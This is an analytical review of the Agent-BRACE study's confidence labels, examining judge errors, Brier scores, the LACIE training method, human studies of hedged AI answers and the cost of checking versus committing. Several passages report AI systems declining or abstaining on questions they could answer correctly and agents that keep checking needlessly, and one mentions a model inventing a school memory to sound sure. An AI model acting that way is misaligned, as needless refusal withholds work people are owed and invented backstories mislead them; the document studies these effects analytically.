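| Plain summary instead of labelled claims | 39.4 | 45.3 | 61.5 / 36.0 / 38.5 |

The best evidence for graded labels comes from the variant that had only "confirmed" and "unknown". With it, the larger model's average fell by 14 points, and the model needed 73.9 steps on Cooking instead of 44.6. The smaller model lost only 4.5 points, mostly because of a drop on Treasure. Over 600 games, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

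Even the larger drop does not show that the policy used the labels as probabilities, because removing five of the seven labels also removes information about whether the agent sees something now, saw it earlier or only inferred it. A policy could benefit from knowing that the agent had already visited a room, whatever probability "almost certain" stands for.

Singh and colleagues attribute the gap between Agent-BRACE and the plain summary to the labels, but the summarizing model was also frozen (not trained) during reinforcement learning. A fairer comparison is between the summary and the frozen belief model, which still wrote labelled claims and beat the summary by about 12 points with the smaller model and 11 with the larger one. Training the belief model along with the policy added more than 20 points in both cases.

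An untrained written belief may even have no effect. Chattopadhayay and Halder tested one on a problem in which the agent knows a tiger is behind one of two doors and must open one, but can listen for the tiger first. The model that kept a written belief got exactly the same results as the one without, and neither ever listened.

The judge's contribution is less clear. Without the two rewards that depend on it, the larger model's average fell by 4 points. The model did worse on Quest and Treasure, but its score on Cooking rose from 69 to 82 per cent, and it took 33.6 steps instead of 44.6. When Singh and colleagues also removed the format and diversity rewards, the average fell by another 14.5 points. For this model, keeping the list well formed and its labels varied seems to have mattered more than the judge's checks on its claims. The smaller model lost only 1.5 points when it trained on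 the success reward alone.

Without the imitation stage and the game-specific prompt, the larger model's average fell 10 points to 69.3 per cent, below Direct-Action. Both were removed at once, so the separate effect of each is unknown. Singh and colleagues argue that imitation taught the belief model only the format, because its format score was high from the start of reinforcement learning, while its correctness score rose from about 0.2 to 0.65 during it.

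Singh and colleagues compared seven labels with two, and compared trained belief models with frozen ones. None of these variants changes the direction of miscalibration, so the study did not compare an underconfident agent with an equally overconfident one. To test whether underconfidence is safer, researchers could keep the claims the same, make every label one step weaker for one group of agents and one step stronger for another, and compare how often each group wins.

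## How often Agent-BRACE's labelled claims were true

Singh and colleagues also measured how often the belief model's claims were true. They grouped the claims by label and had the judge model compare each one with the true state of the game. They then compared each label's truth rate with its nominal probability, which they set at about 1 for "confirmed", 0.75 for "probable", 0.50 for "possible", 0.25 for "doubtful" and 0 for "unknown". They did this for early steps (0 to 4) and late steps (10 to 15).

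The label "unknown" was furthest from its nominal value. On this scale such claims should almost never be true, but the judge found 68 per cent of them true in the early period and 54 per cent in the late one. The strongest labels were much closer to their nominal values. At least 91 per cent of "almost certain" claims and at least 95 per cent of "confirmed" claims were true in both periods. Singh and colleagues also mention a truth rate of 84 per cent for "possible", but they use it to illustrate underconfidence, so it may not be a measured value.

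The Agent-BRACE paper concludes that the belief model is systematically underconfident and that this is a safer failure than overconfidence. For the second claim, it cites the paper on LACIE, a method for training a model to express confidence in a way that listeners can rely on.

The conclusion is right if "underconfident" means only that the truth rate is above the nominal probability. It is mostly wrong if the word means that the stated probability is too close to even odds:

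| Label | Nominal probability | Truth rate | By truth rate against nominal probability | By distance from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| confirmed | 1.00 | at least 95% | at most 5 points overconfident | at most 5 points overconfident |
| possible | 0.50 | 84% (illustration) | underconfident | underconfident |
| unknown, early | 0 | 68% | underconfident | overconfident |
| unknown, late | 0 | 54% | underconfident | overconfident |

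The figures for "unknown" don't support the argument that underconfidence is safer, because a probability of 0 means certain disbelief rather than hedging. A label with a nominal probability of 1 can't be underconfident. Only labels in the middle of the scale could support the argument, and the only figure for those is the 84 per cent.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether images showed cancerous blood cells, uses a model that separates the two kinds of error. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which is 0 at even odds. The model assumes that

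log-odds of the truth rate = α × log-odds of the stated probability + β

The stated probabilities are too extreme if α is below 1 and too close to even odds if α is above 1. They are too low across the whole scale if β is above 0. The stated log-odds for "possible" are 0, so a truth rate of 84 per cent makes β about 1.66. Singh and colleagues list no number for "almost certain", but Kent's was 93 per cent. Using that number and a truth rate of 91 per cent gives an α of about 0.25, which would make the labels both too low and too extreme. The estimate is fragile because it uses only two points and 91 per cent is a lower bound. But "almost certain" claims would have to be true almost 99 per cent of the time to bring α above 1.

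### Early and late

Singh and colleagues call the two periods stages of training in one place, but steps in the caption of their chart. The numbers fit steps within a game better, since a training game lasted at most 15 steps.

If the periods are stages of training, the fall from 68 to 54 per cent may mean that the belief model learned to reserve "unknown" for facts that are uncertain, as Singh and colleagues suggest. If they are steps within a game, the truth rate can fall without any learning. For example, a list might have ten "unknown" claims, seven of them true. When the agent enters a new room and sees that three of the true claims hold, the belief model relabels them "confirmed". Four of the remaining seven claims are true, so the truth rate drops from 70 to 57 per cent even though the model uses "unknown" the same way as before.

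### Scoring "unknown" as zero

In the prompt, "unknown" means there is no evidence, which is a poor match for a probability of 0. It also oddly ranks below "doubtful", which is only for claims that some evidence contradicts. The natural label for 0 would be "ruled out", which appears in one of the prompt's examples but is not one of the seven labels.

If "unknown" stands for 0.5 instead, the gap in the early period shrinks from 68 points to 18, and the miscalibration term of the Brier score falls from 0.46 to 0.03. In the late period, the gap shrinks from 54 points to 4, and the miscalibration term falls from 0.29 to less than 0.002. Kent would have given "unknown" no number, in which case these claims do not belong in a calibration chart.

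It is also somewhat unclear what the judge was verifying. Singh and colleagues print five of the agent's belief lists, which contain eight "unknown" lines in total. None of the eight makes a claim that could be true or false; examples are "Whether the shelf contains any items is unknown" and "The location of the cookbook is unknown". A judge could set such a line aside as unverifiable, or accept it as true because the agent does not know, for example, where the cookbook is.

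The judge's instructions make the second outcome quite likely. One of their examples of a true claim with a badly chosen label is "unknown" applied to something that is plain from the true state. But the true state includes the whole game, so it contains the answer to nearly everything the agent doesn't yet know. If the judge followed this example, it counted claims the agent rightly labelled "unknown" as true claims with labels that were too weak. The grading rule could then account for some of the 68 per cent.

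### Labels that describe evidence

The definitions of the other labels cause a milder version of the same problem. The belief model should call a claim "possible" if the agent has not yet been to the place but has some reason to believe the claim. How often such claims are true depends on the game. A door described as leading south, like the one in the pantry, almost certainly does, so most claims of this kind will be true. A belief model that follows the prompt will then look underconfident, and it could improve its calibration only by departing from the prompt's definitions.

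"Almost certain" means that the agent saw something earlier and has seen nothing since to contradict it. Objects in these games mostly stay where they are until the agent moves them, so we would expect a truth rate above 90 per cent from a model that copies its old claims correctly. In a house where other people also move things, the same rule would produce more false claims, and the label would look overconfident.

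The diversity reward may add to the hedging, because it rewards the belief model for spreading even true claims over the whole scale. Suppose 80 per cent of the claims are true and the model spreads its claims evenly over the five labels with listed probabilities, which average 0.5. The truth rate would then exceed the listed probability by 30 points on average, however well the model sorted its claims. Even if it put every false claim under "unknown", its "doubtful" claims would all be true.

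Most of the claims were probably true. The correctness score reached about 0.65 during training, which is possible only if the judge considered at least 65 per cent of the verifiable claims true. Nobody has tested whether the diversity reward causes the hedging, which could also come from the prompt or from the lists by GPT-5.4 mini that the belief model learned to imitate. If the two periods are stages of training, there is also some evidence against the diversity reward as the cause, because the labels became more varied during training while the gap for "unknown" got smaller.

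There are good reasons to train a model to vary its confidence labels. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three open models gave fewer than 5 per cent of their answers a confidence below 0.5, and that even their wrong answers mostly got high values. Reinforcement learning has trouble correcting this because it can reward only the values a model tries. The researchers therefore added an earlier training stage, in which they gave each sampled answer a target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), then trained on equal numbers of answers for each target. Their model learns to use the whole scale by training on answers that differ in how likely they are to be right, whereas Agent-BRACE's reward encourages a spread of labels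 whether or not the claims differ in this way.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, also reward spread directly. Their model gives a numerical confidence with each answer, and one of its rewards favours confidence values it has seldom used. Their main measure is the share of questions the model can answer while keeping its error rate at or below 5 per cent. On mathematics questions, this share was 42.4 per cent with the full method and 20.1 per cent without the reward for spread. The full method also ranked right answers above wrong ones better than training with a Brier-based reward did (AUROC 0.84 against 0.68). But its calibration error on these questions was higher (12.5 points against 8.7), even after Rodriguez and Rohrbach had rescaled the confidence values. They note that they don't train the model to match its confidence to the probability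 of being correct. Other parts of their reward differ too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spread, but it does show that varied confidence values can be useful for ranking answers and still be inaccurate as probabilities.

### Errors by the judge

The judge had the true state of each game in front of it, so it did not have to guess where the cookbook was. It still had to match loosely worded sentences to a long description, and it will have made some mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how such mistakes distort a measured rate. Let q₁ be the share of true claims that the judge accepts and q₀ the share of false claims that it rejects. Then

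judged rate = (q₀ + q₁ − 1) × true rate + (1 − q₀)

and solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (judged rate + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

A judge that sometimes accepts false claims inflates the truth rate most for the labels with the largest share of false claims. Suppose the judge accepts 97 per cent of true claims and rejects 70 per cent of false ones. Both rates are invented, but the first, q₁, can't be much lower, because the judge accepted at least 95 per cent of the "confirmed" claims.

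| Label | Judged rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| confirmed | 95% | 97% |
| possible (illustration) | 84% | 81% |
| unknown, early | 68% | 57% |
| unknown, late | 54% | 36% |

The correction hardly affects the strong labels, but it moves the late figure for "unknown" from slightly above 50 per cent to well below it. If "unknown" stands for 0, judge errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the judge would have had to accept 68 per cent of false claims in the early period. If it stands for 0.5, errors of ordinary size could reverse the conclusion.

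The judge's errors could also produce the fall between the two periods. Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that a comparison can rank two sets in the wrong order if the judge is more accurate on one of them. If exactly half of the "unknown" claims were true in both periods, and the judge accepted 39 per cent of the false ones in the first period but only 11 per cent in the second, the judged rates would be 68 and 54 per cent. The judge also sees each claim's label when assessing it, so its accuracy may differ between labels.

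Singh and colleagues describe the claims as "independently verified", but the judge model that verified them also supplied the rewards for tracking and correctness during training. The belief model therefore learned to write claims that this judge accepts. If the judge tends to accept vague claims, training encourages them and the check then counts them as true, so the measured truth rates could rise even if the real ones did not.

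### The falling Brier score

Singh and colleagues also report that the average Brier score of the larger model's claims during Quest games fell from 0.40 at the start to about 0.28 by step 14, while the share of claims labelled "confirmed" rose from 21 to 52 per cent. Both scores are above 0.25, the score for giving every claim a probability of 0.5, so with these nominal probabilities the labels did worse than a constant answer. This contradicts their statement that the score stays well below the chance level of 0.25.

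They take the fall as a sign that the labels became better calibrated. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (2024) warns against this inference and gives a standard way of splitting the score:

Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration here is the average squared gap between stated probability and truth rate, so lower is better. Resolution is how much the truth rates vary between labels, and uncertainty is T(1 − T), where T is the share of all claims that are true. The score can fall without calibration improving, either because the agent separates true claims from false ones better or because more of its claims are true.

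The change in the mix of labels is enough to account for the fall. A "confirmed" claim has a nominal probability of 1, so with a truth rate of 95 per cent these claims score 0.05 on average. If r is the average score of all the other claims at the start, then

0.21 × 0.05 + 0.79 × r = 0.40

which gives r = 0.493. Now keep both scores fixed and change only the share of "confirmed" claims to 52 per cent:

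0.52 × 0.05 + 0.48 × 0.493 = 0.26

The average falls from 0.40 to 0.26 although no label has become more accurate. Singh and colleagues observed a slightly smaller fall, to 0.28, which would require the other claims to get a little worse, from 0.493 to about 0.53. If every "confirmed" claim is true and scores 0, the change in mix alone lowers the average to 0.24.

More "confirmed" claims are a gain because they mean the agent has seen more of the game. But any agent that walks around and correctly reports what it sees will produce a falling curve like this one, even if its labels for everything else are useless.

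The starting score is also high largely because "unknown" is given a nominal probability of 0. A claim at 0 scores 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, so the early "unknown" claims score 0.68 on average, while a claim at 0.5 always scores 0.25. Suppose all claims other than the "confirmed" ones are either "possible" or "unknown". About 57 per cent of them would have to be "unknown" for their average score to be 0.493. If "unknown" stood for 0.5, the overall score would be 0.21 at the start and 0.15 at step 14. Both are below the chance level, so the labels would do better than a constant answer throughout, but all the improvement during the game would still come from the growing share of "confirmed" claims.

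### What the policy learns from the labels

The policy sees only the words, not their nominal probabilities, and earns a reward during training when it wins. If exits labelled "possible" nearly always turn out to be real, a policy that walks through them will win more often than one that hesitates, and training will reinforce walking through them. The policy may then learn to treat "possible" as a signal to go ahead. Its move through the patio door is consistent with this, although a policy that interpreted the word literally might have done the same.

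Once a policy has adapted in this way, it can treat each label according to how often claims with that label have been true, so it doesn't matter much if the label's nominal probability is wrong. Rodriguez and Rohrbach rely on a similar fact when they rescale their model's confidence. The rescaling keeps the answers in the same order, so it doesn't change how many questions the model can answer at a given error rate. In the blood-cell experiment, too, the researchers could recover a participant's original judgements by recalibrating if the participant had moved them all towards 0.5 by the same rule.

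Even a policy that has adapted to the labels can't tell open questions from claims that are usually true if both are labelled "unknown", unless the rest of the line distinguishes them. If the share of "unknown" claims that are true really falls from 68 to 54 per cent during a game, a policy that learns one meaning for the label will be somewhat wrong at both the start and the end.

Words change meaning in this kind of training. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which agents learned to communicate in human language and were then rewarded for completing a task. The agents' language drifted far from ordinary usage but remained useful to them. In *NeLLCom-Lex* (2025), a study of small neural agents, the gap between the agents' word meanings and people's grew sharply after reinforcement learning in every condition. According to *Towards Developmentally Plausible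 Rewards* (2025), such drift is likely when speaker and listener train together, and keeping the listener fixed largely prevents it.

Agent-BRACE's two models train together, and the belief model earns part of its reward when the policy wins, so the meanings of the confidence labels could drift. Several parts of the training discourage this. The belief model starts by imitating how GPT-5.4 mini uses the labels, the judge halves the credit for a badly chosen label, and the training algorithm penalizes the policy for moving far from the original language model. Singh and colleagues did not measure how far the meanings drifted.

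Other readers of the list can't adapt. Kumar and colleagues used language models that they did not train, including Llama-3.1-8B and Sonnet 4.6, because developers often can't retrain the model that makes the decisions. Such a model must rely on the ordinary meaning of "possible", and so must a person who reads the agent's notes. Even a trained policy may be misled in a new game where the labels have different truth rates.

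This is a problem for the claim that Agent-BRACE's underconfidence makes it safer. If the policy has learned that claims labelled "possible" are usually true, it will act on them about as readily as if they were labelled "probable", so the weaker label will not make it more cautious. If it has not learned this, the label may make it more cautious, but it may also waste moves checking claims that are nearly always true.

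### How to settle these points

The judge is the easiest problem to fix. TextWorld can list every fact that is true at any point in a game, so a program could check claims about rooms, doors and objects directly. Researchers may still need a language model to turn the agent's sentences into a form the program can read, and they should compare its output with people's on a sample of claims for each label. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 hand-checked examples are enough to narrow the uncertainty about the true rate to less than 10 percentage points when a judge accepts 90 per cent of true claims, rejects 70 per cent of false ones and accepts 30 per cent of all claims.

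Truth rates should exclude lines that only state that something is unknown. For those lines, researchers could prompt the belief model for the probability that the cookbook is in each room, and score the answer. They should also record the training stage and game step of every claim. Comparing the same steps at different stages of training would show whether the belief model learned to use its labels better. Following individual claims through a game would show whether the truth rate of "unknown" falls only because the agent has confirmed the easy claims. Researchers could report the Brier score separately for each label or hold the mix of labels constant.

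To find out whether the diversity reward causes hedging, researchers would have to train two belief models that differ only in whether they receive that reward, then compare how often the claims given each label are true.

The policy needs a separate test. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes testing two agents on the same events, letting them rely only on the terms they use alike, and repeating the test later to catch drift. For Agent-BRACE, researchers could give the policy pairs of belief lists that differ in a single label and check whether its action changes. They could then replace every "possible" with "probable" and measure the win rate with the policy frozen and again after training it on the altered lists. If the win rate falls with the frozen policy and recovers after training, the policy depends on what it has learned about each label, and the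 nominal probabilities are a poor guide to how cautiously it will act.

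## LACIE: a training method that counts false acceptance as the worst error

Singh and colleagues cite *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) for their claim that underconfidence is safer. Stengel-Eskin and Bansal also co-wrote the Agent-BRACE paper. *LACIE* is about trivia questions and presents a way to train language models to sound sure when they are right and unsure when they are wrong. The training treats a wrong answer that someone believes as the worst outcome. The paper assumes this and does not test it.

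### The speaker and the listener

LACIE creates its training data with a game between two models. The speaker answers a trivia question in a sentence or two and conveys how sure it is. The listener accepts or rejects the answer. People usually ask questions because they don't know the answer, so the listener has to judge by how sure the speaker sounds. The researchers prompt the listener to pretend it knows nothing about the world. Models follow this instruction poorly, so the researchers also blank out the answer.

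A model can sound sure without a phrase like "I'm certain" by taking an authoritative tone, adding details or inventing a backstory. One model supported its answer about Pearl Harbor by saying it remembered reading about the attack in school.

The researchers had Mistral-7B, a small open model, answer 10,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset ten times each. Another copy of Mistral-7B served as the listener and gave each answer a probability of acceptance. The researchers counted an answer as accepted if this probability was above the median, 0.66.

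### The preference order

Each answer is right or wrong, and the listener accepts or rejects it. LACIE ranks the four outcomes like this:

right and accepted = wrong and rejected > right and rejected > wrong and accepted

The training algorithm takes two answers to the same question and makes the higher-ranked one more likely relative to the other. The ranking allows five kinds of pairs, and the researchers used 2,757 of each. In three kinds, the lower-ranked answer is a wrong one that the listener accepted, and in the other two it is a right one that the listener rejected. The algorithm uses only the order, so the training includes no measure of how much worse a false acceptance is than a false rejection.

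The preference order rewards confidence that matches correctness more than correctness itself. If the listener rejects both a right answer and a wrong one, the wrong one ranks higher, because the speaker should have sounded surer of the right one.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues call their order conservative and cite earlier findings that overconfidence destroys users' trust. They also warn that the order may not suit applications where usability matters more than safety. They did not train a model with the bottom two outcomes tied or swapped, so their results can't show that this order is better than another.

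LACIE ranks a wrong answer that the listener rejects as highly as a right answer that the listener accepts. Agent-BRACE doesn't use this ranking, and it gives no correctness credit for hedging a false claim.

### What the training changed

The researchers trained three models and tested them on 1,000 new TriviaQA questions, with Mistral-7B again as the listener. In the table, precision is the share of accepted answers that were right. The researchers calculated AUROC and calibration error from the listener's probabilities.

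| Speaker | AUROC | Calibration error | Precision | Questions not answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.15 → 0.12 | 56% → 69% | 1% → 25% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.57 → 0.72 | 0.19 → 0.12 | 55% → 70% | 13% → 35% |
| Llama3-70B | 0.53 → 0.80 | 0.27 → 0.14 | 58% → 84% | 13% → 33% |

Before training, the listener could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Training the same models only to prefer right answers, without a listener, also helped, but the AUROC was on average 13 points lower than with LACIE.

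The models also learned to abstain, for example by saying "I don't know", although no training example contained an abstention. They mostly abstained on harder questions, but before training, Llama3-70B had correctly answered 47 per cent of the questions it later declined. After training, its accuracy over all questions fell from 58 to 46 per cent.

The chat version of Llama3-70B, the most accurate model, shows why the preference order matters. Its precision rose only from 76 to 79 per cent, while the share of its right answers that the listener accepted fell from 98 to 87 per cent. Given the model's accuracy of about 74 per cent, the listener accepted about 6 fewer wrong answers and rejected about 8 more right ones per 100 questions. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a false acceptance is than a false rejection.

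Training can also reduce confident mistakes without this asymmetry. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a reward of 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one, where p is the model's stated confidence. This equals 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error used in the Brier score, so it favours neither underconfidence nor overconfidence. Training with this reward made the model unsure, rather than confident, when it was wrong.

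### The human test

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested whether people would respond as the listener model did. They showed five people recruited online answers from Mistral-7B, before and after training, to 100 questions, half of which the untrained model had answered correctly. After they excluded answers to questions that the participants already knew, 79 answers from the untrained model and 78 from the trained one remained.

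| | Before training | After LACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right, rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong, accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong, rejected | 10 | 24 |

The participants accepted 47 per cent fewer wrong answers, a statistically significant difference. The number of right answers they rejected rose from 6 to 7, which was not significant, but each group had only 37 right answers. If we treat the judgements as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in the false rejection rate runs from a fall of about 15 percentage points to a rise of about 20. The test therefore can't rule out a considerable increase in false rejections.

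The instructions also favoured caution. Participants scored a point for accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, lost a point for accepting a wrong one, and lost only half a point for rejecting a right one. With these scores, accepting an answer pays only if it is more than 57 per cent likely to be right, although the instructions put the line at 50 per cent. (The scores did not affect the participants' pay.)

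The benefit does not depend on this weighting. Participants scored 6 points with the untrained model and 33.5 with the trained one. With a full-point penalty for both kinds of error, they would have scored 3 and 30. LACIE helped because people rejected many more wrong answers and hardly any more right ones. An underconfident model that hedged on everything would not have had this effect.

### What people do with hedged answers

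Hedges that fall on the wrong answers can do harm, as Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, found. They showed 210 people recorded conversations in which someone told GPT-4.1 which puzzle piece to place. The participants had to decide whether to accept each move or to intervene, for example by undoing it or asking for an explanation. Only about 36 per cent of the moves were right. Most participants could not see the board and had to rely on one of four versions of the model's messages:

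| Message | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, plus hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% |
| Description, plus hedges when the model was unsure | 60% | 50% |

The researchers had to know which moves were wrong to hedge only on those. A real system can use only the model's own uncertainty, which in this study separated right moves from wrong ones no better than chance.

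Compared with the description alone, hedges based on that uncertainty would lead people to reject about 7 more right moves in every 100 and about 4 more wrong ones. The hedges would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong move did more than 1.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. These differences were not statistically significant, so the ratio is only a rough illustration. When a wrong move had no hedge, people accepted it slightly more often than with the description alone (62 against 56 per cent), perhaps because they took the missing hedge as a good sign.

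People can learn to correct for a consistent bias. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge over 50 rounds whether an AI was right, using only its stated confidence, and told them the result each time. In the first ten rounds, people judged correctly 55 per cent of the time with an overconfident AI and 62 per cent with an underconfident one, whose confidence was too low across the whole scale. In the last ten rounds, the figures were 87 and 88 per cent, so underconfidence was no safer once people had learned what the numbers meant. Overconfidence may have done more harm at first because the participants seem to have started out too trusting. Li and Steyvers estimate that they initially took a stated confidence of 50 per cent to mean about 65.

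Studies of overconfidence sometimes leave out the effects of too much caution. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked bilingual people whether they would rely on an AI's answer to a hard trivia question or look it up. In English, they relied on strongly worded answers 66 per cent of the time. On a different set of questions, 11 per cent of GPT-4o's strongly worded English answers were wrong. Rathi and colleagues multiply the two figures to get a 7 per cent risk of relying on a wrong answer. By the same method, people would look up a right answer 30 per cent of the time. Whether this is too much caution depends on how long it takes to look something up. People were also more likely to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English.

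LACIE's preference order matches what some people say they want. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight AI users. The users generally found a right answer with low confidence confusing but acceptable, and said that a wrong answer with high confidence would damage their trust. But in an experiment with 5,151 people, confidence labels had only small effects, which disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right.

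LACIE increased abstention, which can affect how people treat later answers. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied 455 people making financial decisions with an AI whose advice was always sound. For some of them, the AI withheld advice on two of the first six decisions. On the last two decisions, people who considered themselves experts took the AI's advice 53 per cent of the time if it had withheld advice earlier and 38 per cent if it had not. Everyone else took it 68 per cent of the time if it had withheld advice and 73 per cent if it had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

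Which error is worse also depends on what people can do after rejecting an answer. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that health workers who reject a right answer can fall back on their training and colleagues, while those who act on a wrong one may give a patient the wrong dose. A quiz team has no such fallback. Quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) missed 3.9 per cent of their chances to benefit from an AI's right answer. When they had the right answer themselves, the AI misled them 1.7 per cent of the time.

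### From a listener to an exploring agent

LACIE's ranking of false acceptance as the worst error makes sense for an agent about to do something it can't undo, such as using its only key. The benefit of well-placed hedges should also extend to agents with limited moves, because they need to know which of their beliefs to check.

Before that point, an agent that doubts a true claim can check it, which makes the error easier to correct than in LACIE, where the listener decides once and a right answer it rejects is lost. But each check uses up a move, and LACIE's training and tests don't measure that.

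The agent in Agent-BRACE also reads its own labels, and its policy can adapt to weak ones, much as the participants in Li and Steyvers's experiment adapted to an underconfident AI. LACIE's speaker, by contrast, learned to communicate with a listener that did not change during training.

Signs of uncertainty don't always lead people to check more. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of displaying a model's uncertainty. When the display marked uncertainty about the relations within an answer, people clicked fewer links and searched the web less, but they did not agree with the AI more often. They also reported relying more on the AI, including its uncertainty information.

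## Check or commit: what each kind of miscalibration costs

LACIE has no penalty for checking, but an exploring agent incurs one with every check. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) studies this penalty with a game called Pandora's box. A prize worth 1 lies in one of several closed boxes, each with a known probability of holding it. On each turn the agent can check a box to see whether the prize is there, or commit to one, which ends the game. If it commits to the right box, it receives γᵗ, where t is the number of checks so far and γ is between 0 and 1; otherwise it receives nothing. Each check therefore reduces the remaining reward by 5 per cent if γ is 0.95, and by 40 per cent if γ is 0.6.

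### Two boxes

With only two boxes, let p be the probability that the prize is in the more likely one, so p is at least 0.5. (Both meanings of "underconfident" agree in this range.) If the agent commits to that box without checking, it earns p on average. If it checks either box first, it learns where the prize is and earns γ. It should commit when p is above γ and check when p is below γ.

A miscalibrated agent makes the same comparison with the wrong number. If p is above γ but the agent's label is below it, the agent checks needlessly and loses p − γ. This is at most 1 − γ, when the prize is certain to be in the likelier box. If p is below γ but the label is above it, the agent commits rashly and loses γ − p. This is at most γ − 0.5, when the boxes are equally likely. (If γ is below 0.5, committing is always better.)

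| γ | Most that needless checking can lose | Most that rash commitment can lose | Average loss, labels 10 points too low | Average loss, labels 10 points too high | Average loss, labels 30 points too low | Average loss, labels 30 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

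When each check takes only a small share of the reward, committing rashly can lose nine times as much as checking needlessly. When each check takes 40 per cent of the reward, checking needlessly can lose four times as much as committing rashly. The maximum losses are equal when each check takes 25 per cent of the reward (γ = 0.75).

These limits are worst cases. An agent loses 0.45 at γ = 0.95 only if p is 0.5 and it claims to be more than 95 per cent sure. A label that is wrong by 10 points can cross the threshold only if p is within 10 points of γ, so the agent loses at most 0.10 in either direction.

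The averages in the table assume that p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. They equal d², where d is the smaller of the size of the error and the distance from γ to the end of the scale (1 for labels that are too low, 0.5 for labels that are too high). At γ = 0.6, errors of 10 points do the same harm on average in both directions, even though the worst cases are far apart. At γ = 0.95, underconfidence does less harm on average because it only matters when p is in the 5 points above the threshold.

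A miscalibrated label does no harm if its stated confidence and the true accuracy are on the same side of the threshold. In Singh and colleagues' illustration, "possible" stands for 0.50, but the claims it labels are true 84 per cent of the time. At γ = 0.95, an agent should check in either case, so the weak label doesn't change its decision. At γ = 0.6, an agent that takes the label literally checks and earns 0.60, when it would have earned 0.84 by committing.

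With more than two boxes, a failed check leaves some doubt. If q is the probability of the likeliest box and V is the value of playing on without it, checking that box is worth

γ × (q + (1 − q) × V)

This threshold equals γ only if V is 1, which means that one failed check is enough to identify the right box. Ding and colleagues state the rule "commit above γ, otherwise check" for any number of boxes, but this formula, which comes from their proof, shows that the threshold can be lower. Suppose there are three equally likely boxes and γ = 0.45. After a failed check, the best move is to guess between the remaining two, so V is 0.5 and checking is worth 0.45 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.5) = 0.30. Committing at once is worth 0.33, so it is the better choice even though 1/3 is below γ. An agent that follows the simple rule will therefore sometimes check too much, even if its beliefs are perfect.

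The game also ends when the agent commits, whereas an agent that repeatedly makes the same kind of choice can learn from a rash one.

### Checks that settle nothing

In the two-box game, one check removes all doubt, but an agent that writes "probable" whatever it finds will keep checking if that label is below the threshold for committing. If it already has the right box, n needless checks at γ = 0.95 lose 1 − 0.95ⁿ. One check loses 0.05, five lose 0.23 and twelve lose 0.46, slightly more than the worst possible loss from rash commitment. The case for underconfidence when each check loses little therefore depends on checks raising the agent's confidence.

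Agents sometimes keep checking when it no longer helps. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions to answer with a search tool and a budget of eight actions. In some runs, the tool returned only paragraphs taken from other questions. The agents recognized these results as useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time. Yet after five such judgements in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7 per cent of the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one on its own. When the researchers made it answer, it was right on 114.

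Weak beliefs do not fully explain this behaviour. Zhang and colleagues also asked three smaller models to estimate their chances of success if they answered now and if they continued. One overestimated the value of continuing, but another the value of answering now. At 595 decision points where Llama-3.1-8B's own estimates favoured answering, it answered only 32 times. Stronger confidence labels would not help such an agent much, because it rarely acts on its own estimates.

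*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), which trains agents in games with hidden rules, gives an example of how expensive excessive checking can be. An untrained agent found an option worth 93.29 after a few inspections, but it inspected all 14 options to rule out a better one. The inspections cost 134, so it ended with −40.71. After training, the agent stopped at eight inspections, which cost 27, and chose the same option for a net 66.29. In another example, the untrained agent made the opposite mistake. It began spending before it had looked at every item, and then could not afford the one it chose.

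### What a check is worth

Decision analysts compare the price of a check with the value of the information it gives. One measure of that value is the buying price, which *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* defines as the most one should pay for the information. In the two-box game, knowing where the prize is raises the expected payoff from p to 1, so the information is worth 1 − p. A check lowers the payoff by 1 − γ. Comparing this loss with the value of the information gives the same rule as before, and shows that an underconfident agent overestimates what a check is worth. If p is 0.90 and the agent's label stands for 0.75, the agent will give up as much as 0.25 for information worth 0.10.

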